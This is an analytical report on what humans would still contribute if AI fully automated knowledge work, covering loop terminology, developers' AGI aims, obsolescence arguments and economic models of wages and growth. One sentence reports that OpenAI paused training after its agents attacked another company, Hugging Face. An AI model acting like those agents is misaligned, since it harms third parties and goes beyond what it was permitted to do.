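# What Role Humans Keep When Knowledge Work Is Fully Automated

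## Knowledge work, automation and the human in the loop

Knowledge work is paid work whose main product is information, analysis, design or decisions. Accountants, lawyers, programmers, engineers, scientists and most office workers do it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already carry out parts of it, and several companies want to build systems that would do most of it better than people can. Full automation of knowledge work is still hypothetical. The question here is what would follow from it, and above all what people would still contribute to work that machines could do from beginning to end.

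### Knowledge work and its tasks

*The Rise of the Knowledge Sculptor* (2025) traces the idea of the knowledge worker to the management writer Peter Drucker in 1959. Writers on the subject define its scope differently. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of how people use a chatbot, uses "information work" to mean creating, processing and communicating information, and notes that "knowledge work" usually refers to non-routine, complex problem-solving. The definition given at the start covers both, because full automation would have to include routine work such as payroll as well as complex work such as physics.

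Drucker returned to the subject forty years later in *Knowledge-Worker Productivity* (1999), where he argued that knowledge work differs from manual work because the worker must first determine what the task is. A worker who puts wheels on cars on an assembly line doesn't have to ask what to do, but a nurse has to decide whether to sit with a patient or fill in forms. Drucker reports that nurses at one large hospital disagreed about what their task was, with some answering patient care and others satisfying the physicians. They did agree on which chores got in their way, such as paperwork and phone calls from relatives, and once a clerk took these over, the time nurses spent at the bedside more than doubled.

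Drucker also thought that quality matters differently in factory work and knowledge work. A factory's products need to meet a minimum standard, while in a medical laboratory the number of tests matters much less than how many of the results are valid. Much knowledge work therefore consists of deciding what a document is for before it is produced and judging its quality afterwards. Drucker held that only knowledge workers themselves can define their task. But he was comparing them with factory hands and the engineers who organised their movements, and did not consider a machine that might choose its own task, so his claim cannot settle whether people will keep that part of the work.

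For example, a company that makes electric bicycles is considering selling them in Portugal. Its sales director commissions a report on the Portuguese market. An analyst researches prices, import rules and competitors' sales, then writes the report, and a colleague checks the figures and the reasoning. Based on the report, the director opens two shops in Lisbon. Six months later, the director sees from the shops' sales that nobody is buying the cargo model and commissions another report to find out why.

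Economists who study automation look first at the tasks that make up an occupation, and only then at the occupation as a whole, because a technology rarely does everything that a worker does. O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, breaks about 1,000 occupations into some 19,000 tasks. A system that collects competitors' prices in seconds is of no use for the phone call to a Lisbon distributor who will talk only to someone he knows. Asking whether AI can "do the analyst's job" obscures these differences between tasks, as well as how employers respond to automation. Cash machines took over handling deposits and withdrawals, a core task of bank tellers, yet the number of teller jobs rose. As Tomlinson and colleagues retell the case, branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and tellers spent their time on relationships with customers. The case shows why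 job losses can't be inferred directly from a list of automated tasks, but it is a poor guide to a world in which machines can build those relationships too.

Task lists are incomplete too, as the same researchers acknowledge, because the "connecting glue between tasks" also contributes to the value of work. For example, while reading up on import rules, the analyst might realise that the price comparison should have left out refurbished bicycles. That insight belongs to neither task. Anyone who argues that machines can do the job because they can do each task has to explain who or what will make such connections.

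### Automating a task and helping with it

*Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) defines automation as the use of technology to perform tasks with minimal human intervention. With assistance, a person still does the task, but faster or better. A system that writes a Portuguese report from an analyst's notes automates the writing, while one that suggests a clearer sentence as the analyst types assists with it.

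Whether AI automates a task or assists with it depends on how broadly the task is defined. A chatbot that summarises a trade journal for an analyst has automated the summary and assisted the research. Tomlinson and colleagues studied this difference in 200,000 conversations that people in the United States held with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between January and September 2024. They had a language model label each conversation twice, once for the work activity the user was trying to accomplish and once for the activity the AI performed. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities had nothing in common. The AI performed two activities on average for every one the user pursued. So a person who reports "help with research" may well have handed over several smaller tasks completely. Copilot could also help with a broader share of people's work than it could do itself, though the researchers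 point out that models have improved dramatically since 2024, and the study's proportions describe an early stage.

More recent accounts of the workplace are similar. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) summarizes research on ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude as showing that people use AI widely but shallowly, and seldom automate a piece of work from end to end. They set the objectives, plan, choose and combine outputs, and evaluate the results. A large field experiment it cites found that knowledge workers saved time with no detectable change in their mix of tasks. This evidence covers what people now do with the systems. It does not measure what the systems could do without people, and it cannot show which of the remaining human steps are necessary and which are kept out of habit.

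### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *in the loop* when a process needs their input or approval to continue. A person is *on the loop* when the process runs by itself while they watch and can intervene. Someone in neither position is *out of the loop*.

Suppose an AI system now researches and writes the bicycle company's report. If the system must wait for the colleague to sign off the report and for the director to approve the shops, both of them are in the loop. If the system checks its own report and rents the shops without waiting for approval, but the director can follow each step on a screen and stop it, she is on the loop. If it picks the market, writes the report, rents the shops, reads the takings and starts on the next report while nobody follows any of it, everyone at the company is out of the loop.

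Much of this vocabulary comes from the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted armed robots by whether they can fire only on human command, under the supervision of an operator who can override them, or without any human input. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, trace the history of the terms and the ethical assumptions that came with them. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, generalizes them to any process: direct human involvement, human oversight of an otherwise automated process, and no human presence. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines brought the terms into civilian AI as degrees of oversight, as Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* describes. Businesses use the terms more loosely, and "human in the loop" often just means an employee who checks the AI's output. A Goldman Sachs executive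 told Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), that the bank uses human "checkers", especially for sensitive work.

The terms are harder to apply to offices than to weapons, because the decision to fire is a single act, while the market report passes through six steps. It is therefore fair to ask anyone who promises a human in the loop which loop they mean. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, describes the same problem in its own field, where the terms mean different things depending on how narrowly or broadly one draws the loop, and many who use them never specify it. If the loop covers only the writing of a single report, the director is outside it, since she commissions the report and then waits. She is inside it if it runs from one commission to the next, because nothing happens until she has chosen a market and decided about the shops.

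A person in the loop, or on it, can also have only nominal control. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* warns that information and time-sensitive decisions will often move too fast for a human to intervene. If the system signs the leases four seconds after it finishes the report, the director has the power to stop it but almost no time to use it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that human-in-the-loop arrangements vary widely in technical design and are prone to failures that the person often cannot control. Even a diligent colleague will miss a wrong tariff if he sees the finished report but none of its sources.

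### Roles and the removal test

Being in the loop is therefore different from contributing something. This report uses *role* to mean a human contribution, paid or unpaid, whose removal would change what the work produces, what someone decides or whom the work serves. We can test whether a person has a role by removing them, letting the process continue and seeing what changes.

"Let the process carry on" is essential to the test. If company rules require the colleague's signature, his absence will stop everything, but only because of the rule, so the test removes the rule too. He had a role if one report in fifty then goes out with a mistake he would have caught. If every report goes out exactly as before, he was in the loop but had no role. Without the director, the system might look into Norway instead of Portugal, or decide that the company should make scooters. She has a role if the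 choice would have been different. The people who ride the bicycles are a more unusual case. They approve nothing and are outside the loop under any definition, yet without them the report would serve someone else or no one.

The test has three weaknesses. First, its result depends on what replaces the person, so an analyst who has a role this year may have none once the next system arrives, even if the analyst's work is no worse. Second, it can easily miss rare effects. A checker who has rejected nothing for a year may still catch an error in the thirteenth month, or his presence may have made the analyst more careful. Third, it detects any change, not only improvement, so showing that people should have a role takes a separate argument. Axios notes that the case for keeping humans in the loop depends on their making better decisions than AI, which is not always true. A director who overrules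 a correct report has a role by this definition, but the company would do better without it.

### Weak and strong automation

Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, distinguishes *weak automation* of science, in which people keep important parts of the work, from *strong automation*, in which they are redundant. He opposes the strong kind. NYU Tandon's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports his concern about what researchers would have left to do if systems read the literature and generated hypotheses. The distinction applies fairly easily to other knowledge work. If machines research, write and check the Portuguese report while the director still chooses the market and decides about the shops, the automation is weak. It is strong if the company could remove her, the analyst and the colleague without making the reports or the decisions any worse.

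Weak automation of every part of a job can add up to strong automation of the whole. *Remaking the landscape of scientific expertise*, a sociological study based on 26 interviews, examines projects to automate science, funded by DARPA (the US Defense Department's research agency) and others. The projects divide scientific work into tasks a machine could perform. Individual projects often preserve some role for a human scientist, but together they amount to a blueprint for automating all scientific work. Similarly, the bicycle company might buy one system that writes reports for people to check and, from another supplier, one that checks reports people write. Both suppliers can truthfully promise to keep a human in the loop, but with both systems the company may need nobody for either task.

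The best-known target for the technology is economic. OpenAI's Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Systems could meet this definition without outperforming humans at all such work, and whether meeting it would make human thinking obsolete is debatable.

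### Job, income and role

Discussions of automation often conflate three things that a person might lose. A job is paid work for an employer or client. An income is money from any source, including wages, dividends and pensions. A role is a contribution that passes the removal test. The analyst has all three. The colleague whose signature changes nothing has a job and an income but no role. The company's retired founder has no job but lives on her dividends, and she also has a role if her shareholder vote can still keep the company out of Portugal. If a member of a Lisbon cycling club writes in, unpaid, to say that the brakes slip on wet cobbles, and the letter leads to a new brake, that member has a role but no job or income from it.

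Replacing people's lost wages would not by itself give them back a role, and people can keep a role that is unpaid. In *Built for broad benefit*, a statement of OpenAI's plans, Altman and Pachocki (2026) write that they do not want to automate everything and that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing". They do not say whether anyone would earn a living from it.

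## Whether the stated aims of AGI make human thinking obsolete

OpenAI's Charter does not describe what people would do once machines outperformed them at most economically valuable work. Both supporters and opponents of building such machines have often inferred that human thinking would become obsolete. Whether they are right depends partly on what developers intend to build, and developers' statements about this differ considerably.

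### What developers say they are building

The Charter's definition of AGI has lasted since 2018. OpenAI co-founders Brockman and Sutskever repeated it almost word for word in *The OpenAI Mission* when the company adopted a new legal structure to raise more capital.

OpenAI has since added the target of building an automated AI researcher, a system that does research on AI itself, by March 2028. The company presented the target on a livestream in late October 2025, according to *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025). The Decoder described the goal at the time as a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent projects. OpenAI's later wording is more cautious. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wrote that AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by that date, in tandem with its own researchers, and OpenAI's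 *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, describes a system that works "under human supervision". Fortune (2026) nevertheless takes the 2028 system to be one that could set its own research questions. A system could do that under human supervision, but the supervisor would then monitor the research rather than take part in it.

Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces for training AI systems, has the more sweeping aim of enabling "the full automation of the economy", which its founders announced in April 2025 (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, *Mechanize, Inc*). They measure the market in wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. In the simulated offices, systems would practise coordinating with others and changing priorities after an interruption, parts of a job that task lists tend to miss. The founders admitted that models at the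 time were unreliable and could not carry out long plans. Outsource Accelerator, a trade news site, reports that Barnett expects full automation to take 10 to 20 years and his co-founders 20 to 30.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, forecast a much shorter timeline for office work. In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that AI would reach human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as expecting AI to fully automate most of what lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff do at a computer within 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, covered the interview under a headline that used "all" instead of "most".

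Three months before the forecast, Suleyman (2025) wrote in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that Microsoft aimed for a "humanist" superintelligence that would "support and grow human roles, not take them away". Superintelligence is AI that goes far beyond human performance, and Microsoft's version would consist mainly of systems specialised in one domain, with limits on their autonomy. The aim of growing human roles is hard to reconcile with the forecast unless those roles lie outside the professional tasks that machines take over.

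Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, distinguishes his company's aim from those of its rivals. Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter he signed in July 2025, promises everyone an AI that helps them pursue their own goals. He contrasts this with the view that superintelligence should automate all valuable work while humanity lives "on a dole of its output". In an essay of August 2026, he wrote that he could not understand why anyone who expected AI to end most jobs and "much of humanity's relevance" would rush to build it. Fore (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says the future will have an ‘abundance of jobs’*, reports that he instead predicts an "abundance of jobs", though with a "difficult period" if automation outpaces retraining. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* identifies the essay's main thesis as invention over automation. The writer Cal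 Newport observes that some other AI leaders have also begun to pull back from talk of automation.

But a change of tone is weak evidence of a change of product. These aims differ much more in who directs the system, and for what purpose, than in what it can do. If a personal superintelligence helps the bicycle company's analyst write a better report on Portugal, the director can use one too, and may find she no longer needs the analyst. Microsoft's plan does restrict the systems themselves, but several specialised ones together could still do most of an office's work.

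### The obsolescence argument

The inference from these aims to obsolescence has three steps:

1. Developers build a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.
2. Buyers of that work choose the better and cheaper producer.
3. Human thinking therefore stops being a needed input.

The first gap in the definition is the word "most". Suppose knowledge work accounts for 60% of a country's wages and manual work for 40%. A system that outperformed people at all knowledge work but no manual work would count as AGI under the Charter. So would one that outperformed them at all manual work and a quarter of knowledge work. In the first case, there might be no market for human thinking, while in the second, most of that market might remain. The definition therefore leaves room for some human work to survive, but that work may not include any thinking. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki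 (2026) writes that AI needn't exceed all human capabilities to be very useful or very dangerous, because it "just needs to surpass enough of them".

The work left to humans can matter more than its size suggests. OpenAI expects that as it automates more of its research, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. At the bicycle company, once a system writes the report in an hour, the director's week of deliberation becomes the slowest step. She has a role for as long as nobody can automate her part, but the delay is also the best reason for a developer to try to automate it.

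A system that outperforms people can also cost more than they do. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI computing a day, at the prices the company charges customers, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million, far more than a bicycle company pays an analyst. But a single market report would need only a small fraction of that computing, and OpenAI expects automated research to lower the cost, so expense seems more likely to delay machines replacing people than to prevent it. Buyers also consider more than price and quality. The Lisbon distributor who talks only to people he knows will not switch to a machine because it is cheaper. Comparative advantage can also keep people in paid work even where machines do everything better.

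Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, think competition will push people out anyway. They compare two ways of cleaning rooms. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, so the number of clean rooms depends on the number of cleaners, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They apply this reasoning to virtually every job. It fits the analyst, whose hours limit how many markets the company can study, better than it fits the director, who contributes a choice as well as hours. A thousand systems choosing markets for the company would not simply give it more of what she provides.

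The same essay treats full automation as inevitable, which would mean that the stated aim will be achieved. As evidence, it cites inventions that people arrived at independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The founders argue that attempts to stop a technology fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. They accept human cloning as an exception, which they explain by saying it would take decades to give anyone an edge. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people can choose which technologies to develop first. Jan Kulveit objects that the essay ignores the possibility that humanity could get better at acting together.

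Simultaneous invention is good evidence that somebody will build what has become possible, but much weaker evidence of what employers, courts and governments will let the invention do. Developers can also hold back, at least for a while. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models after its agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face. Mechanize's founders could answer that this is only a delay, which they allow for. Forecasts deserve the same caution as aims. When Suleyman made his, Angelo reports, lawyers and accountants were using AI for document review and routine analysis, with marginal gains in productivity. Those findings describe early systems and can't refute a forecast for 2027, but they show how much he expected to change in a short time.

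Finally, a skill can still be worth having when it is no longer needed for production. The economist David Autor (2024) lists typesetting and spell-checking among the kinds of expertise that once earned a premium and no longer do, but people still benefit from being able to spell. People kept playing chess after programs could beat everyone, and a scientist may value working out a result that a machine already has. These benefits don't give the analyst an income or a role at the bicycle company, however.

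### Togelius's objection to the economic definition

Julian Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, doubts that outperforming people at most valuable work is a coherent goal, because the value of a task depends on who or what can do it. When machines take over valuable work, it becomes less valuable, and people mostly stop doing it and find other valuable work. He imagines telling someone a thousand years ago that very few people would farm, and that many would instead be management consultants, financial controllers, rheumatologists or software developers, jobs that nobody then could have foreseen. He argues that people will likewise invent new jobs in response to AI, and finds it "preposterous" to claim that any technology would be better than people at whatever they come up with.

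Togelius also imagines taking a large language model to the distant past, along with a computer and a big battery. The model couldn't milk cows, harvest wheat or build a boat. It could give advice, but an economy in which nearly everyone has to farm can support only a few advisers, and it would take generations to develop before it could make good use of the model. Which work counts as economically valuable therefore depends on the time and the culture. So does which work counts as requiring intelligence, since people raise the standard each time machines meet it. He concludes that AGI is a useless and even misleading concept.

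His case against the definition is stronger than his prediction about people. For a fixed target, a developer would have to list the work that people were paid for at some date, such as 2018. A system could then outperform people at most of that work while they earned their living from work that wasn't on the list, and human thinking would not be obsolete. If the list instead changed to include whatever currently pays, meeting the target would come much closer to making people obsolete, but the system would have to keep outperforming them at work that didn't exist when it was trained. The Charter does not specify which list applies.

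The prediction that people will always find new work is based on history, which has so far supported it. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) cites a finding by Autor and his co-authors that most people now work in specialties that appeared after 1940. Zuckerberg similarly points out that app developers and electric vehicle technicians barely existed a generation ago.

The reply is that earlier machines could not do the new jobs people moved into. The mechanical reaper put farmhands out of work, but it could not do the bookkeeping jobs their grandchildren took. If machines learn new work faster than people do, people will no longer be able to move into new jobs this way, because machines will already be doing those jobs by the time anyone has trained for them. The blog Jabberwocking adds that there has been only one Industrial Revolution, that it mostly replaced muscle power, and that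 a single case cannot predict every later one. Suleyman expects superintelligence to have an open-ended ability of "learning to learn" and to surpass people in all conceivable activities. If he is right, it would also surpass them in any activities they invent in response to it.

Much then depends on how quickly machines learn new work compared with people. Cheap AI might, for example, create demand for a new kind of specialist to settle disputes between companies' automated purchasing systems, with training that takes three years. The job would offer a career if machines needed twenty years to learn it, but nobody would start the training if machines needed only two months. In the United States, air traffic controllers had median pay of $132,250 in 2022, nearly four times that of crossing guards. Autor attributes the difference to expertise that takes years to acquire and is therefore scarce.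 If a developer could copy that expertise onto any number of machines, it would not stay scarce for long, and the higher pay would be at risk.

Nobody can measure how quickly machines will learn jobs that don't exist yet, so the reply shows only that Togelius's pattern could break, not that it will. He could also answer that people will look for new work that machines do badly. That answer holds only as long as such work exists, perhaps because customers want a person to do it.

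### Critics who accept the inference and reject the aim

Some critics think the argument is broadly right about AGI and conclude that nobody should build it. One is Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) describes the technology on its present course as a "faster, smarter, cheaper alternative to people". The phrase covers quality and price, which together determine the buyer's choice.

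Aguirre defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. People have all three, and he argues that a system that matched them on all three could replace them entirely. Systems that lack at least one can remain tools. A chess program, for example, beats every human player but can't run a company. He wants developers to build such tools and governments to block the full combination, through caps on computing power and strict liability for the most dangerous systems. He thinks the caps are enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

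Aguirre and the founders of Mechanize (Barnett and colleagues) agree that companies left to themselves would replace workers, but disagree about whether anyone can stop them. Aguirre cites nuclear weapons as evidence that governments can limit a technology. Barnett and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same example, because many countries built and stockpiled the weapons despite international efforts. Treaties have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without abolishing them, which partly supports both views. If limits on AGI had similar results, they would delay the obsolescence of human thinking in some places and leave it possible in others.

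In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The statement listed economic obsolescence and disempowerment among its concerns, along with human extinction. The systems it sought to ban would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. That is a higher bar than the Charter's, and it removes the room for human thinking that the Charter's word "most" leaves.

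In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson distinguished AI that imitates people, and so substitutes for them, from AI that augments them by letting them do things they could not do before. Workers can insist on a share of what they help to produce while they remain indispensable, but once machines can replace them, they lose that bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. The trap is that people without economic power also lose the political power they would need to change their situation. Brynjolfsson thought that researchers, executives and policymakers all had excessive incentives to automate, including taxes that fall more heavily on labour than on capital. He did not regard the outcome as fixed, unlike Mechanize's founders, who expect augmentation to last only while AI systems have limited capabilities.

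On his argument, an analyst who becomes obsolete at the bicycle company loses both a salary and the power that came from being able to refuse work. A payment from the state could replace the salary but not that power, because the company would no longer need the work the analyst could withhold.

### The answer that people would be freed

Developers often reply that people would be free to do other things. Zuckerberg wrote in a 2025 letter that 90% of people were farmers 200 years ago, and that technology has "steadily freed" much of humanity to concentrate on pursuits it chooses. OpenAI expects people to create new economic opportunities for themselves as they explore what the tools can do. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil go furthest in *Life after work* (2025), where they predict that AI will "liberate people from work" to study, play games, socialise or travel, and that future law may treat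 human labour as "superfluous or even inhumane".

These replies differ on whether people will still be needed for work. Most of the people who left farming went into other jobs, so Zuckerberg's example supports the view, which Togelius shares, that human work moves elsewhere. Mechanize's founders accept that human labour will stop being needed and argue that this is good news, citing the decline of child labour as a precedent. As machines made families richer, parents stopped sending children to work, and societies came to see childhood as a time for school and play. The comparison shows that people can be better off when they are no longer needed for work. But those children had parents to provide for them, and they had little say in how the household ran. Adults who stopped working would need some other way to secure both support and influence.

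Altman and Pachocki, who lead OpenAI, take a position between these. They reject full automation as unfulfilling and dangerous, and maintain that the human role becomes more important as systems improve, because people will make trade-offs and bring values and taste to the work. Pachocki writes elsewhere that society must "enshrine an intrinsic value to being human" in a world where AI could perform most tasks. This suggests that he doesn't expect the market alone to protect people's standing, since there would be less need to enshrine anything if human judgement were certain to stay valuable as an input.

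### What the argument establishes

With its gaps filled, the argument supports the conclusion that a piece of work no longer needs human thinking if three conditions hold: a system does the work better at a lower total cost, buyers are free to choose the system and want only the result, and the system learns any new work that replaces the old before people can. If all three hold, neither the developer's good intentions nor calling the product an assistant will keep the analyst employed.

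The conclusion applies to one piece of work at a time and assumes that somebody wants the work done. The second step of the argument includes a buyer who chooses between producers, and no step replaces that buyer with a machine. The bicycle company can stop needing a person to write about Portugal and still need someone to decide that Portugal matters. Comparing performance and price can't settle whether a machine could make that decision too, or whom the company would then be serving, because those are questions about goals and authority.

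## Why jobs and abundance are separate questions

Even if a machine outperforms a person at everything, a buyer who compares only price and performance may still hire the person. The machine can't do two jobs in the same hour, so it can be worthwhile to leave one of them to the person. Economists call this comparative advantage, a principle from David Ricardo's theory of trade between countries. It is a common reason for expecting some paid work to survive AGI. The principle is sound, but it guarantees very little about how much that work would pay.

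### Comparative advantage and what it pays

Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or answer 1,000 customer queries, while a person can write one report or answer 50 queries. The machine is 100 times faster at reports and 20 times faster at queries. But in the time it takes to write one report, the person could have answered 50 queries, and the machine only 10. The person therefore gives up fewer reports per query than the machine does, so the person should answer queries.

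The machine would need three minutes to answer the 50 queries that the person answers in an hour. If the person answers them, the machine can use those three minutes to write five more reports, whereas the person would add only one by spending the hour on reports. A company with a fixed number of machines would therefore lose five reports an hour by leaving the person idle.

If the company can rent a machine for $2 an hour, three minutes of machine time cost $0.10, so it has no reason to pay a person more than that for an hour of queries. The job could pay $20 an hour only if machine time cost $400 an hour, and machine time has been getting cheaper quickly. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, whose study of the market appears in Taylor's *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives freely available online* (2026), found that the price of what they call intelligence had fallen roughly a thousandfold.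 Another fall of that size would cut the most the company would pay from ten cents to a hundredth of a cent.

Scarce machines would have the opposite effect. If nobody could build more and customers paid $50 a report, an hour of machine time would be worth $5,000, and a person who saved three minutes of it could earn up to $250. The person's skills are the same in both cases. Comparative advantage determines which task the person should do, but the pay depends on how scarce machine time is.

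The economist Daniel Susskind calls this a "general equilibrium limit" to automation, because the work is left to people once wages and machine prices have adjusted to each other. He adds two other limits: people's preference for human work and moral objections to leaving some decisions to machines. He warns that the tasks left to people may not pay a living wage. In some of his models, workers crowd into a shrinking set of tasks and their wages fall to zero. Even at ten cents an hour, the company might not hire anyone, because a desk and a payroll entry would cost more than the worker saved.

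### Restrepo's economy after AGI

In that example, the price of machine time was given. In a whole economy, it depends on how much computing power there is and what else people want done with it. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo works out where that price would settle in the long run. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, an AI company.

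Restrepo assumes that AGI exists, meaning that some finite amount of computing power, or compute, can do any kind of valuable work, and that compute keeps growing without limit. This work includes physical jobs, which computers do by controlling machinery, and social ones such as therapy. He thinks enough compute could make up for a missing "human touch", and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better medical system because it lacked one. That is persuasive for medicine, where parents mainly want the child to recover, but less so where customers want a human to do the work, because more compute would not make the machine human.

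Even in this economy, machines wouldn't necessarily do everything, because compute is limited at any given time and some of it may be more useful elsewhere. To determine which work machines would take, Restrepo divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck work* must expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods, advancing science and making decisions. *Supplementary work* can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows, without becoming exorbitantly expensive. He suggests crafts, literature, hospitality and judicial work, and adds that academic economists' research may belong here too. These examples are only illustrations, because the boundary depends on what people will want in the future.

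The model then shows that machines eventually take on all bottleneck work. Suppose machines produced the energy and people alone made the deliveries. Energy output could keep doubling as compute grew, but the number of people would not keep growing, so deliveries would hold back the rest of the economy. The economy would do better if some compute were moved into deliveries. People could still make deliveries alongside the machines, but growth would no longer depend on human work.

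Restrepo argues that this result is consistent with Ricardo's original example, in which only one of the two countries has to specialise, although Ricardo is often taken to have shown that each side should. A country with enough resources produces both goods, and its costs then set the price of each. Likewise, the machines in the earlier example can both answer queries and write reports, so their costs set the value of an hour of a person's queries at only ten cents.

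Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, the way people and compute combine changes. Before AGI they can multiply each other's effect, so more compute makes each worker more productive. Afterwards their contributions are simply added together:

output = A × (compute + compute-equivalent of human work) + supplementary work left to people

Here A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. The compute-equivalent of a person's work is the compute needed to replace it, measured on whichever of their tasks takes the most compute to replace. In the example, replacing an hour of queries takes three minutes of machine time and replacing an hour of reports takes 36 seconds, so the person's hour is worth three minutes of machine time.

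Restrepo assumes a competitive market that pays people what they add to output, so wages follow from the formula. Someone who works alongside machines on a bottleneck earns the value of the compute they save. Someone doing supplementary work that hasn't been automated earns less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise the work would be automated. Supplementary work may therefore let people keep a familiar occupation, but its wages can't keep rising with the economy.

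Labour's share of income then shrinks towards zero. The table below illustrates this with made-up numbers. In this example, all human work is equivalent to 100 units of compute, each unit produces one unit of output, and no supplementary work is left to people alone.

| Compute in machines | Total output | Total wages | Labour share | Output lost if half of workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 25% |
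| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.5% |

Wages don't fall at any point in the table. Labour's share shrinks because everything else grows. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second, that the world's computers perform about 10^21 in total, and that they could eventually reach 10^54. On these estimates, eight billion brains have far more capacity than today's computers, so labour's share needn't vanish as soon as AGI arrives, but it would be too small to notice if computers reached 10^54.

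Output grows as fast as compute, or faster if machines also do science, because some compute then goes into finding better ways to use the rest. Restrepo finds no explosive growth in output, since that would require explosive growth in compute.

He also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AGI and produce as they used to. The earlier example shows how this can be true even of someone who earns ten cents an hour. At $2 for an hour of machine time, a report costs two cents, so an hour's pay buys five reports, while the same person working alone could have written only one, though ten cents may still not buy a meal. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if production also needs other scarce resources, such as land, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them.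 He expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. If it didn't, a person on such a wage would notice it in the price of rent and food. The argument is also only about total wages, so some people could lose a great deal while others gained.

### What it means not to be missed

Restrepo's title comes from his closing remarks, where he writes that work has given people both an income and the sense that others would miss them if they stopped. If half of us stopped working today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but after AGI "we would not be missed". The last column of the table shows this kind of change. If half the workers leave, output falls by a quarter when compute and human work contribute equally, but by only half a percent when machines supply 99% of output.

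Everyone could still have a job in this case. Each worker in the bottom row still adds as much as they earn, and an employer who lost one would have to pay for the compute to replace them. But other people's standard of living no longer depends on that work. Similarly, a baker in a town with one bakery might sell as many loaves as a baker in a town with a thousand, but only the first town would go without bread if its baker retired.

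The result covers people only as producers. Restrepo's model starts from a list of valuable work without explaining what makes that work valuable, or to whom. The list includes decision-making, which the model assumes machines can do with enough compute, just as they can generate electricity. That assumption may be right for choosing a delivery route. But the model takes people's wishes as given, so it can't show that people would make no difference in deciding what an economy should produce.

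### If some tasks resist automation

Restrepo describes an economy with no bottlenecks left. In the preliminary paper *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) examine an economy where some remain. They assume that all tasks are essential to some degree, and that plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. A bicycle company with unlimited market reports but brakes for only 100 bicycles can still sell only 100 bicycles, which makes the brakes what economists call a weak link.

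How much the weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another. When σ is below 1, even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. If tasks that account for a share s of the economy became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. Infinitely productive software would raise output by 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. When they apply the formula to all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, output rises by about 19% at their preferred value. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the same figure from a later article by Jones.

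By this calculation, even if machines did all knowledge work, without limit and at no cost, the country might be only a fifth richer. Knowledge workers could lose their jobs without anything like abundance to compensate them. But the 19% gain depends heavily on σ. It rises to 50% if σ is 0.5, and output more than triples if σ is 0.75. In the formula, the replaced office workers also stay idle. If they moved into the tasks that were still scarce, output would rise further.

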